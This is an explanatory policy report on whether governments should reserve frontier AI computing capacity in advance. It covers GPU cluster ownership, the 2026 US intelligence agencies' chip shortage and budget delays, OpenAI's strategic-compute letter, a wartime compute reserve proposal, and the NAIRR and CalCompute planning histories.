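# Public access to frontier AI computing power, and whether governments should secure GPU capacity in advance

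## AI computing hardware and the public sector's share of it

Frontier AI computing power, or frontier compute, means the newest AI chips in installations large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models. Private companies own most of it. Governments also own, lease or subsidise some capacity for public bodies, researchers and other approved users. This is usually called public compute, and examples include the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers and the National AI Research Resource in the United States. A government that wants more can wait until an agency has an approved project and then buy or lease capacity, or it can make an advance reservation, meaning any purchase, contract or legal claim that secures capacity before a specific use is approved.

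Reserving GPU capacity in advance raises three questions. Should governments do it before they have policies for using the capacity? Would it let public bodies do something they otherwise could not? Is it feasible, given the cost of the hardware and the wait for it, which United States spy agencies have recently had to deal with? Answering yes to one question does not require answering yes to the others. For example, someone could think a reserve would be very useful but oppose buying one now because the chips would age while officials decided what to do with them.

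### Chips, clusters and data centres

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. Around 2010 to 2012, AI researchers began to train neural networks on them, because training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and a GPU can do much of that work at once. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, which do the same job as GPUs but differ in the details. People discussing public policy commonly use "GPU" to mean any of these chips.

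Training a frontier model requires a cluster, which is thousands of GPUs joined by a fast network so that they can work on a single task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known cluster in March 2025, with 200,000 AI chips. It estimates that the hardware cost $7 billion and required 300 megawatts of power, about what 250,000 American households use. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) points out that some owners build clusters without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. Two clusters with the same number of GPUs may therefore be suited to quite different work.

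A data centre is the building or campus that houses clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes one of the largest in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The Stargate site that OpenAI will use in Abilene, Texas, needs $32 billion, an area larger than 450 football pitches and enough electricity for the population of Seattle.

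These machines do two sorts of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by processing an enormous quantity of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A large training run occupies a cluster for weeks or months, and its GPUs generally sit close together because they must constantly exchange results, though some companies have begun to spread a run over several sites. A single inference request takes very little computing by comparison, but requests arrive continuously. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025, and inference for around a billion users took the other half. An agency that only wants to run a model for its staff can therefore use modest machines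 in several places, but training a large model generally requires a large cluster at one site.

### What a working cluster needs besides chips

Buying GPUs does not by itself give a government computing capacity, because each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds data and moves it in and out fast enough to keep the chip busy. The leading makers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes virtually every leading AI chip. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes TSMC as a single point of dependency for the whole industry. Nvidia and its rival AMD both design their own chips and have TSMC make them, so a public buyer who switches from one to the other still depends on the same factories.

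Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The chips account for only 11.8 gigawatts of that, and servers, networking, cooling and other equipment take the rest. Adding up the chips' power ratings therefore gives well under half of what a site requires. At Colossus, 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips comes to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Using that as a rule of thumb, a public cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 15 megawatts.

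Practically all of this electricity ends up as heat. In a modern data centre, liquid coolant flows through metal plates, absorbs heat from the server racks and passes it to water, which releases it outdoors, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia has designed its Rubin platform for liquid cooling alone and is dropping fans, according to TechRepublic's *Data Center Power and Cooling Trends for the AI Era*. An older, air-cooled government machine room probably could not take such equipment without a rebuild.

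Aggregate figures show a gap between ordering GPUs and having them in operation. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which comes from an investment firm and relies on public disclosures, tracks GPUs of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell generation. In July 2026 it listed about 100,000 in operation, 309,000 under installation and 1.66 million that owners had only announced, so less than 5 per cent of the total was running. This supports the index's remark that "a GPU order is not a cluster", but some of the announced projects may never go ahead, so the figure is a poor guide to how long any particular order takes.

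### Who owns the machines

The best evidence on ownership comes from Pilz and colleagues, who gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus that, when it began operating, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. They classed a system as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or a university did. A mixed class covered systems with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than 25 per cent of their funding from a government. Who uses a system does not affect its class, so a cluster that a ministry rents from a company counts as private.

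The public sector's share of total computing performance fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025, while the private sector's share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. Mixed ownership accounts for the rest.

Public computing power has kept growing, but more slowly than private capacity. Epoch AI, which maintains the data, calculates that the total power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, enough to multiply it more than thirtyfold in six years, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year. In 2019 the leading machines were Summit and Sierra, which the United States Department of Energy had built for research across many sciences. Early in the 2020s companies found that they could sell products that ran on large AI models, and the resulting investment paid for larger clusters and, in turn, more capable models. Government budgets did not keep pace.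 The most expensive government systems that Pilz and colleagues found, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of their estimate for Colossus, and El Capitan has 22 per cent of Colossus's performance. Governments also tend to build a handful of research machines, whereas a large technology company may build dozens to serve its millions of customers.

These shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a single additional system could shift the distribution noticeably. Coverage is also very uneven. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the dataset includes 43 per cent of Meta's capacity, 20 per cent of Microsoft's, 10 per cent of that of Amazon's cloud business, none of Apple's, and less than 4 per cent of Google's own chips.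 Governments are generally much more open than companies about what they have built, so most of the missing systems are likely to be private, and the true public share in 2025 was probably below 15 per cent. A search of public sources would also miss classified government systems, but these would have to be enormous to offset the missing private ones.

There is no full update for 2026, and in early December 2026 Epoch AI was still giving the 2025 split between sectors. The closest thing to a newer figure is a separate Epoch AI estimate, which covers far more of the world's hardware because it is based on chip sales rather than sightings of individual clusters. By that estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 29 per cent includes the shares of xAI, every Chinese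 buyer, dozens of smaller cloud companies and all public owners, among them the American national laboratories, so a public share above 15 per cent seems unlikely.

Governments are building more AI supercomputers. Stanford HAI counted 44 public or part-public ones in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, as well as 41 in North America and 85 in China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists 185 government-backed AI projects worldwide. Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of them, and governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2024. However, these counts include small university machines and national flagships alike, with no adjustment for size. The largest sites are also growing. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every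 seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that trend held and a government ordered a machine equal to the current record, then opened it 21 months later, the machine would have one-eighth of the capacity of the new record holder.

### Owning chips, using chips and using a model

Public bodies can, at least in principle, use more than the 15 per cent of the world's capacity that they own, because ministries and universities can rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all their hardware from such companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia GPU that serves as a common unit) and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with a wide margin of error on both. Stanford HAI and Pilz and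 colleagues both note that rental makes public and private capacity harder to distinguish, though neither gives a figure for how much public bodies rent.

Pilz and colleagues observe that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can be too expensive for academic researchers, many of whom settle for smaller and weaker models. A renter's access also depends on the contract. A customer who rents on demand, by the hour and without commitment, gets GPUs only if some are free, while one who has signed for a fixed block of capacity has a claim on it even when others want it. A government can therefore secure capacity in advance without owning any chips, provided the contract is firm enough.

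Government backing for a computing project does not necessarily mean that the government owns the chips. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing investments that governments outside the United States support or arrange in their national interest. These projects made up around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of them. In Abu Dhabi, for example, a government department sponsors a national AI cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, which the American company Oracle operates. State ownership also leaves considerable dependence on American suppliers, since a country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies will usually fill it with American chips. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

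Access to chips also differs from access to a company's model. Most people who use a frontier model do so through the developer's website or its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The model runs on hardware that the developer owns or rents, and users receive its answers without handling its parameters. A ministry can use some of the best models this way without reserving any GPUs, but the developer can raise the price, alter the model or withdraw it.

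Even a government with many GPUs cannot run a closed model on them unless the developer agrees to supply a copy. Without that agreement, it can train its own model or run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the countries with model projects in the CNAS index have chosen to adapt open-weight models, because they mainly want to be able to run and modify a model at home without relying on a foreign firm's API or licence.

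South Korea's science ministry sponsored a consortium under the telephone company SK Telecom to train a large model, A.X K1, from scratch. SK Telecom bought the GPUs itself, at most 1,536 of them, which is under 1 per cent of the number in Colossus. The main training run took about 73 days. The consortium then released the parameters under a licence that allows free use and modification. The chips are private property, but any public body with enough GPUs can run the model without asking SK Telecom, which it could not do with a closed model from OpenAI.

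## Delivery times and the chip shortage at United States spy agencies

In May 2026 the press reported that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could not run some of the newest AI models on their classified networks. The main public evidence is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article of 22 May. It relies on unnamed current and former officials. The White House refused to discuss the shortage, and the agencies and their suppliers did not comment, so outsiders cannot check the details.

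### What the agencies lacked

The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", a package that joins Blackwell GPUs to a conventional processor. The superchip needs a data centre with a very large electricity supply and specialised liquid cooling. The agencies had not budgeted enough for such facilities in earlier years, so if they had bought only the chips in May 2026, they would have had too few places to install them.

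The agencies run their classified models mainly on clouds that Amazon Web Services (AWS) operates for the government. These clouds never connect to the public internet, and their data centres are physically separate from AWS's commercial ones. Amazon had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025, but companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified work. The agencies could have moved some problems to their unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centres, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

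Officials in the White House and Congress feared that the agencies were falling behind in testing and using tools that are good at, for example, finding communications intercepts that analysts have overlooked. The agencies lost access to some models, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports no missed intercepts or delayed operations, and it is hard to tell how much the shortage harmed their intelligence work.

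The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly for sites that can support Grace Blackwell chips, but Congress still had to agree. In the meantime, the administration reprogrammed $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. Neither sum is large by industry standards, since OpenAI's Abilene site alone needs $32 billion.

The NSA also kept using an advanced model from Anthropic, even though the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. The dispute began earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to put Anthropic's technology to "any lawful use" and the company resisted. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to continue using the model to work around the chip shortage. Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation.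 Officials were finalising a classified contract that left out the "any lawful use" wording and barred use of the model on Americans' data.

Officials said they accepted Anthropic's terms because the law already forbids the NSA and CIA to gather intelligence inside the United States, so the restriction changed little for them. The hardware shortage probably did strengthen Anthropic's position with a government that had tried to exclude it as a supplier.

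OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate agreement to use ChatGPT even if AWS had installed thousands of Grace Blackwell chips for it.

Suppliers responded over the summer. At the end of June, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported that Amazon had offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, which make capacity cheaper but do not add any. A month later, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) described a plan for new capacity, in which CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres already accredited for secret work. By late August the NSA also wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026),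 and had taken a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing them.

### Waiting for Congress

The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October. When the shortage became public, the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 was already before Congress. Under the ordinary calendar, an agency that first noticed a need in May 2026 would have included it in the request for fiscal 2028 and received the money in October 2027 at the earliest, some 16 months later. The special $9 billion request was meant to avoid that wait.

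By 3 December 2026, more than six months after the White House's approval became public, no vote on the $9 billion had been publicly reported. Congress usually settles intelligence spending in classified annexes, so a decision could go unnoticed for some time. The full-year defence budget, an obvious place to include the money, was still under negotiation, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

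The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for its AI Arsenal initiative in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for hardened data centres at several sites and a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers to put in them. The data centres would be accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the American standard for places that handle the most secret intelligence. The budget documents describe a move away from "funding scattered clusters" towards one organised set of machines, and a Pentagon official said the infrastructure would be government-owned and would support AI across the federal government.

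This comes close to advance reservation as defined at the start, because the purpose is so general. A $4.2 billion line in the same budget, "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", is even vaguer. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the budget document names no sub-programmes and no agency to run them, and that the line received no funding in 2025 or 2026. It may be part of the AI Arsenal.

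Both requests depend on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a spending bill in the Senate with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion through reconciliation, on top of an ordinary budget of about $1.15 trillion. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, acting comptroller Jules Hurst told reporters that the department had put important priorities in the reconciliation package because it allowed more flexibility in how and when to spend the money.

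The choice looked risky from the start. In June, Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no further reconciliation bill. House Republicans proposed one in July with $60 billion for defence, but the AI Arsenal alone would have taken about half of that. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes and that the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections. McDougal (2026) found in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* that three of the four congressional defence committees had drafted bills for the ordinary budget by August, and that none of these drafts dealt with the $350 billion.

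House appropriators added a requirement to scrutinise data centres proposed for military bases, according to Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. They did not fund data centres.

On 1 September Congress passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds spending at the previous year's level, to last until 11 December. Such measures typically do not allow new programmes to start, and this one does not extend money from reconciliation (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The AI Arsenal was therefore held up both because it was new and because it depended on reconciliation money. The Golden Dome missile defence programme, which got most of its earlier money through reconciliation, had the same problem, and its director complained in August that he had no annual budget to fall back on. Fiscal 2027 was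 the 38th year in 50 in which the Pentagon started on temporary funding.

The elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, after which Republicans will be unable to use reconciliation. President Trump demanded the $350 billion again on 12 November. Rainey (2026) wrote in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that some Pentagon officials were by then reportedly working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was still an "open question" whether he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. On 3 December Thune was preparing a bill to combine another stopgap funding measure with the annual defence policy bill. Congress had not passed the reconciliation package, so the AI Arsenal had none of the expected money.

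The Pentagon could still shift money from elsewhere. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that without the package the department would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast", and MeriTalk reported that the department might have to cut purchases of traditional weapons.

### From the money to a working model

An appropriation only permits an agency to sign contracts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon's reliance on one-time money. It reports that almost a year after the previous reconciliation law passed in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of that law's money to contracts or other obligations. Much of the money was for items such as munitions and ships, and an agency that already has a cloud contract with AWS could probably move faster. Still, administrative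 delays can continue after Congress votes.

The table shows the whole sequence. Most of the times are lower limits, because officials have given few dates for the later steps.

| Step | Evidence from the 2026 case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | A need noticed in May 2026 would normally enter the budget for the year starting October 2027 | About 16 months, including a punctual vote in Congress |
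| Appropriation of a special request | The $9 billion became public on 22 May; the defence budget was unsettled on 3 December (Rosenberg and Rainey) | Over 6 months so far |
| Contract and chip order | The Pentagon had committed half of its 2025 reconciliation money after almost a year (Senate Appropriations Committee) | Up to a year for the first half of the money; delivery of the chips comes on top |
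| Building, power and liquid cooling | Amazon announced its upgrade in 2025; the agencies were still short in May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | At least 5 months, and a "significant delay" still to come |
| Security accreditation | The AI Arsenal sites must qualify as SCIFs (DefenseScoop) | The Pentagon has given no date |
| First use | The NSA needed a new contract with OpenAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | Unknown; negotiation can overlap with building |

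Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because some steps can run at the same time. The AI Arsenal plan, for instance, is to build its sites concurrently and buy the first GPUs under the same initiative. But the early steps alone are slow. If Congress approves the $9 billion in mid-December 2026, seven months after the request became public, and contracts follow at the pace of the 2025 money, half of the $9 billion would still be uncommitted around the end of 2027, about 19 months after the shortage became news. The agencies would not yet have any of the capacity that half is meant to buy.

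AI developers replace their best models much faster than that. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Congress in a letter that frontier models improve "on a timescale of months". In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it was running OpenAI's o3 model on its Venado supercomputer, and nine months later Lehane described o3 in his letter as the "then-frontier" model. At that rate, developers would replace the frontier model at least twice in 19 months. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so the hardware would probably be a generation old as well.

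The $800 million removes only the wait for a new appropriation. The chips still need a site with enough power and cooling, and the site still needs accreditation.

Agencies must also pay for the software that puts a model to use. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly in early June, but the $87.6 billion emergency request the White House sent Congress later that month contained no dedicated money for AI software. The military mostly pays for such software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and the war with Iran had drained them. Lackey acknowledges that his firm, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would benefit from the extra funding. His complaint is still fair, because GPUs would do little for a military command that could not afford the software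 to run on them.

### How much of the delay comes from secrecy

A civilian ministry would face some of the same delays, since it too would have to wait for a budget, sign contracts, and find a building with enough power and liquid cooling. It also could not count on finding spare GPUs when the money came through. Commercial demand was so high in the first half of 2026 that Anthropic suffered outages and at times rationed its service at peak hours, even though computing capacity is essential to its business.

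A ministry with no secrets to protect could have used the newest ChatGPT through OpenAI's API. The CIA and NSA had a similar option on their unclassified networks, and the main objection to it was the risk to classified information. Secrecy is therefore the main reason these agencies could not use the newest models when other customers could. It also limited their choice of suppliers and prevented them from quickly converting ordinary data centres.

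The case best supports securing capacity early for organisations that, like spy agencies, cannot put their data on shared commercial machines. Tax authorities and health services also hold confidential records, but they can often use commercial clouds under contract, so their problem would probably be milder. The case is less relevant to university researchers, who want to train models and study how they work internally, and are more likely to be held back by price.

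The shortage is also a weak argument for advance reservation because the agencies already knew they wanted the chips to analyse intelligence and test new models. They had failed to pay for a foreseeable need, which is different from declining to buy capacity before anyone had a use for it. A defender of early purchase could reply, correctly, that the need was less foreseeable than this suggests, since new models use more computing power than many experts expected even a year or two before. But that also makes it harder to buy the right chips early. An agency that had stockpiled GPUs in 2024 would have had the generation before Blackwell, which might have run Mythos but would not have met the requirements of the newest ChatGPT.

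This evidence suggests that an accredited building with ample power and liquid cooling, ready for whichever chips came next, would have helped the agencies most. They could have started work on it before choosing a model or a chip. Keeping the building unused until the chips arrived would have cost money, but it would have aged much more slowly than the GPUs.

### OpenAI's letter and the petroleum comparison

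Lehane's letter, dated 26 May 2026, cites the New York Times article published four days earlier. In it, Lehane asked the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers to treat "strategic compute" as a matter of national security. By this he meant a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff, ready for the government to run frontier models. His main argument was that new computing capacity takes much longer to set up than new models take to arrive, so a government that waits may still be preparing for the last jump in capability when the next one comes. He was particularly concerned with cyber defence, and said OpenAI had seen a sharp jump in both offensive and defensive cyber ability from one model generation to the next.

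The letter does not propose a number of GPUs, a budget or a form of contract. Lehane left it to Congress and the administration to find the best approach, but said the problem went beyond a one-time funding request.

He compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the United States government's stock of crude oil in underground salt caverns. The government created the reserve in the 1970s, after an Arab oil embargo, to protect the country against interrupted supplies and foreign pressure. As with oil, a shortage of compute can do serious damage before anyone can add supply, and the industry's dependence on TSMC makes a disruption easy to imagine.

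The comparison with an oil reserve is weak in other respects, and Lehane conceded that there were "distinctions" without listing them. Crude oil stored underground is about as useful after decades, while a GPU loses value every time Nvidia releases a better one. A government also cannot save computing time for later, because the work an idle GPU could have done today is lost. Lehane seems to have seen part of the problem, because he asked for compute that is "refreshable", which presumably means that the government would keep replacing the chips, at permanent expense. His own example, Venado, is a research supercomputer, not an idle stockpile.

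OpenAI has a commercial interest in the government getting more suitable hardware, because the government could then spend more on OpenAI's models. The letter also promotes two of the company's cyber security offerings by name. The shortage put OpenAI at a disadvantage against Anthropic, a close rival, in selling to the spy agencies, because the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Grace Blackwell while Anthropic's Mythos could also run on the older chips. Public money for new chips would remove that disadvantage.

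The argument about timing may still be right. The officials who spoke to the New York Times described the same delay, and slow progress in Congress since May has made it longer. Lehane also asked for capacity "under government control", which the government could presumably use for competitors' models. But a company in OpenAI's position gains from a large reserve whether or not the government uses it well, so its letter is little help in deciding how much to buy.

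### A compute reserve for wartime

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank focused on technology and national security, describes a more specific plan in a video caption of August 2026 (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2026). Its analyst Andreas Theodoropoulos proposes a Strategic Compute Reserve, in which the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance and have them secured and certified in peacetime, so that they could switch to classified work in a war. The proposal is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, an arrangement dating from the Cold War that lets the Pentagon call on airlines' aircraft in a crisis. Companies would go on using the chips in normal times, so the government would not have to keep them idle.

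Theodoropoulos bases the case on the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. United States forces used the Maven Smart System, software that helps them identify and prioritise targets. According to the caption, classified workloads rose 89 per cent from one month to the next, and the daily volume of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, rose 4,425 per cent to a peak of 20 billion. The caption does not give a source for these figures or define "classified workload" precisely.

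If these figures are right, they support arranging capacity beforehand. A rise of 4,425 per cent is roughly a 45-fold increase, from about 440 million tokens a day. No step in the table above is fast enough to meet that increase within 38 days.

The Iran figures are less convincing as evidence that the military needs an enormous reserve. Twenty billion tokens a day is about 230,000 a second. If each GPU handled 1,000 tokens a second, which is a rough assumption, about 230 GPUs could handle this at a steady rate. Even at 100 tokens a second, it would take about 2,300, not many more than SK Telecom used to train its A.X K1 model. Uneven demand and spare machines for breakdowns would raise the total, but it would still be small compared with a frontier cluster. Theodoropoulos expects a war with China to need far more computing power than the Pentagon now plans for. That may well be true, especially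 if AI agents take over more of the work, but the Iran figures alone are not enough to tell how much more.

Early certification is probably the most useful part of the plan. Companies cannot quickly convert commercial data centres to classified work, so a contract for access would be worth little in a war if the security work had not already been done. Somebody would have to pay for that work years in advance, and then pay to keep the sites up to standard as their owners replaced the chips. The plan would also leave the May 2026 shortage largely unsolved, because the CIA and NSA needed the new chips for everyday work and the Pentagon could call on the reserve only in wartime.

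## Which decisions must come before the purchase and which can wait

Reserving GPU capacity in advance makes sense only if a government can buy hardware first and settle at least some of its policy later. A decision can wait if the operator could later change it by reordering a queue or loading different software, but the government has to make it before signing if a change would mean replacing equipment, moving it or paying off a supplier.

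### Decisions that the purchase fixes

The type of chip limits which models a cluster can run, as the spy agencies found when the newest ChatGPT required Grace Blackwell. It also limits what research the cluster can support. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute briefing that drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, notes that academics who run scientific simulations often need large systems with a different design from those that train or run AI models. A government that buys the wrong design can do little except sell it or keep it despite its limits.

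Site, power and cooling are at least as hard to change. A site with enough electricity for 10,000 GPUs cannot run 30,000 until somebody builds more supply. However, a government can sign a contract for the site first and leave the choice of chip to a second contract.

The security level determines who can use the machine. Converting it to classified work later is slow, so a government that might need classified work has to specify this at the outset. But classifying the site just to be safe would in practice shut out most students, foreign researchers and start-ups.

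The length of the contract determines how long the government has to keep one generation of chips. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it, so a five-year term commits the government to five years of payments. The right to cancel, or to sublet (let somebody else use the capacity and pay for it), also has to be in the original contract. A supplier may grant these rights to win the order, but it has little reason to add them after signing.

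### Decisions that can wait

Scheduling software assigns GPUs to jobs, and most jobs end within days or weeks. The operator can therefore change who gets time, and for which projects, without changing the hardware. The European Union has done something like this on a large scale. Davies and Vipra report that its EuroHPC programme redeployed existing resources to train AI models for fields such as health care and climate research.

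Prices are also easy to change. EuroHPC gives research projects free access, while some Chinese cities issue vouchers that cut the cost of computing by 40 to 50 per cent for AI start-ups and researchers. A government could start with either policy and switch to the other the following year, if its budget covered the difference.

Choosing models before the purchase would usually be a mistake. New models arrive much faster than new data centres, so a list approved at purchase would be out of date before the machine opened. The exception is a buyer that needs a particular closed model, because it must get the developer's agreement and the chips that the model requires.

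The two groups of decisions are connected, since the right hardware depends on who will use it. According to Davies and Vipra's interviewees, most researchers and start-ups need small clusters for development work, along with better software and technical support. Companies working on AI often want flexible access on demand, without bidding for time on a large shared system. Public agencies tend to have a specific application in mind and particular requirements for security and data. One enormous cluster would serve some of these users badly. So a government can choose individual users and projects later, but before the purchase it needs to know roughly what sort of users it is buying for.

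### Three years of planning for the National AI Research Resource

The United States planned its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) before providing any computing. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, and the White House science office to form a task force. The act did not pay for machines. The task force's 12 members began work in June 2021 and published their final report on 24 January 2023.

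They recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion to acquire computing and other resources in several rounds so that the equipment would stay current. They proposed that a separate organisation run the resource from day to day. Researchers and students at American universities, non-profit bodies and government agencies would be eligible to use it, as would small companies with certain federal grants.

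The government did not provide the $2.6 billion, but on 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. It opened 86 days later, on 24 January 2024. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that the government worked with 26 corporate and non-profit partners. The pilot combined time on federal supercomputers with cloud credits and other resources that firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia donated, so it could begin without a new cluster.

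The planning produced a cost estimate and a clear set of eligible users, which probably helped the NSF meet the short deadline. The agency also had experience from running ACCESS, a programme through which researchers apply for time on advanced computers. The speed of the launch is good evidence that allocation rules can wait. An agency that knows its users can write workable rules in about three months, much less time than it takes to build a data centre.

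The delay is harder to value. If private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, the average rate Epoch AI estimates, their capacity increased about twentyfold between the law and the pilot. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the pilot's capacity equals roughly 5,000 H100s, which they think is probably too little for the country's researchers. If the NSF had bought Nvidia's A100 GPUs in early 2021, they would have been a generation old by January 2024 but still good enough for much academic work, especially if most researchers need only small clusters.

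The planners were responsible for only part of this delay. Forming the task force took about five months and its work took 19. The last 12 months passed after the plan was finished, apparently for lack of money. Congress could have funded a modest first cluster in 2021 while the task force worked out the rest. Most of the task force's later decisions concerned eligibility, management and future spending, and the NSF could have applied them to a cluster it already had.

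### CalCompute, a plan that waited for its own funding

California's CalCompute is a proposed public cloud computing cluster for researchers and others who cannot afford enough commercial capacity. It began in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. One draft of the bill would have required the state's technology department to hire consultants to create the cluster. Another put planning first, with a consortium to design the cluster and a report due by 1 January 2026.

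Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, he objected to how the bill regulated AI models by size, not to the cluster. Wiener revived CalCompute in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. By then, the deadline for the report had moved to 1 January 2027.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for an unpaid consortium of 14: four members from universities and national laboratories, four technical experts, three from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates. The consortium's report must cover California's existing computing infrastructure, CalCompute's cost, governance and possible funding sources, the process for choosing users and projects, the technology workforce, and any partnerships with companies. The CalCompute section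 takes effect only if the Legislature appropriates money for it.

The law contained no money, although a supporter at the Economic Security Project, an advocacy organisation, welcomed it as "an investment in the computing power" for public-interest AI. In April 2026 the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) listed a budget request for other duties under SB 53 but none for CalCompute. The state left CalCompute out of its budget in May, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026).

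The state could not appoint the official consortium because it had no appropriation. With the approval of the Government Operations Agency, an independent group formed one and recruited researchers from seven California universities. The group, a non-profit also called CalCompute, appealed online for about $13,700 to write the report, including $10,000 to rent computers and the rest for AI tools. At the start of December 2026 it still expected to finish by 1 January. The volunteers' version has no clear legal standing because the section of the law that calls for the report is not in force.

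The cluster did gain an important supporter on 16 November, when the Government Operations Agency recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. StateScoop reports that the money would come from a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety. The agency also wants independent testing to be compulsory throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Demand for the cluster could therefore be considerable.

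Waiting has benefited California, because a machine bought in 2025 for students and start-ups might have been unsuitable for testing unreleased models. SB 53 describes a cluster for research and wider access, but these tests may require the developer to put a copy of the model on the machine, and a developer would probably insist on much tighter security than a university normally provides. The survey of existing computers could also save money if it finds spare capacity that institutions are willing to share.

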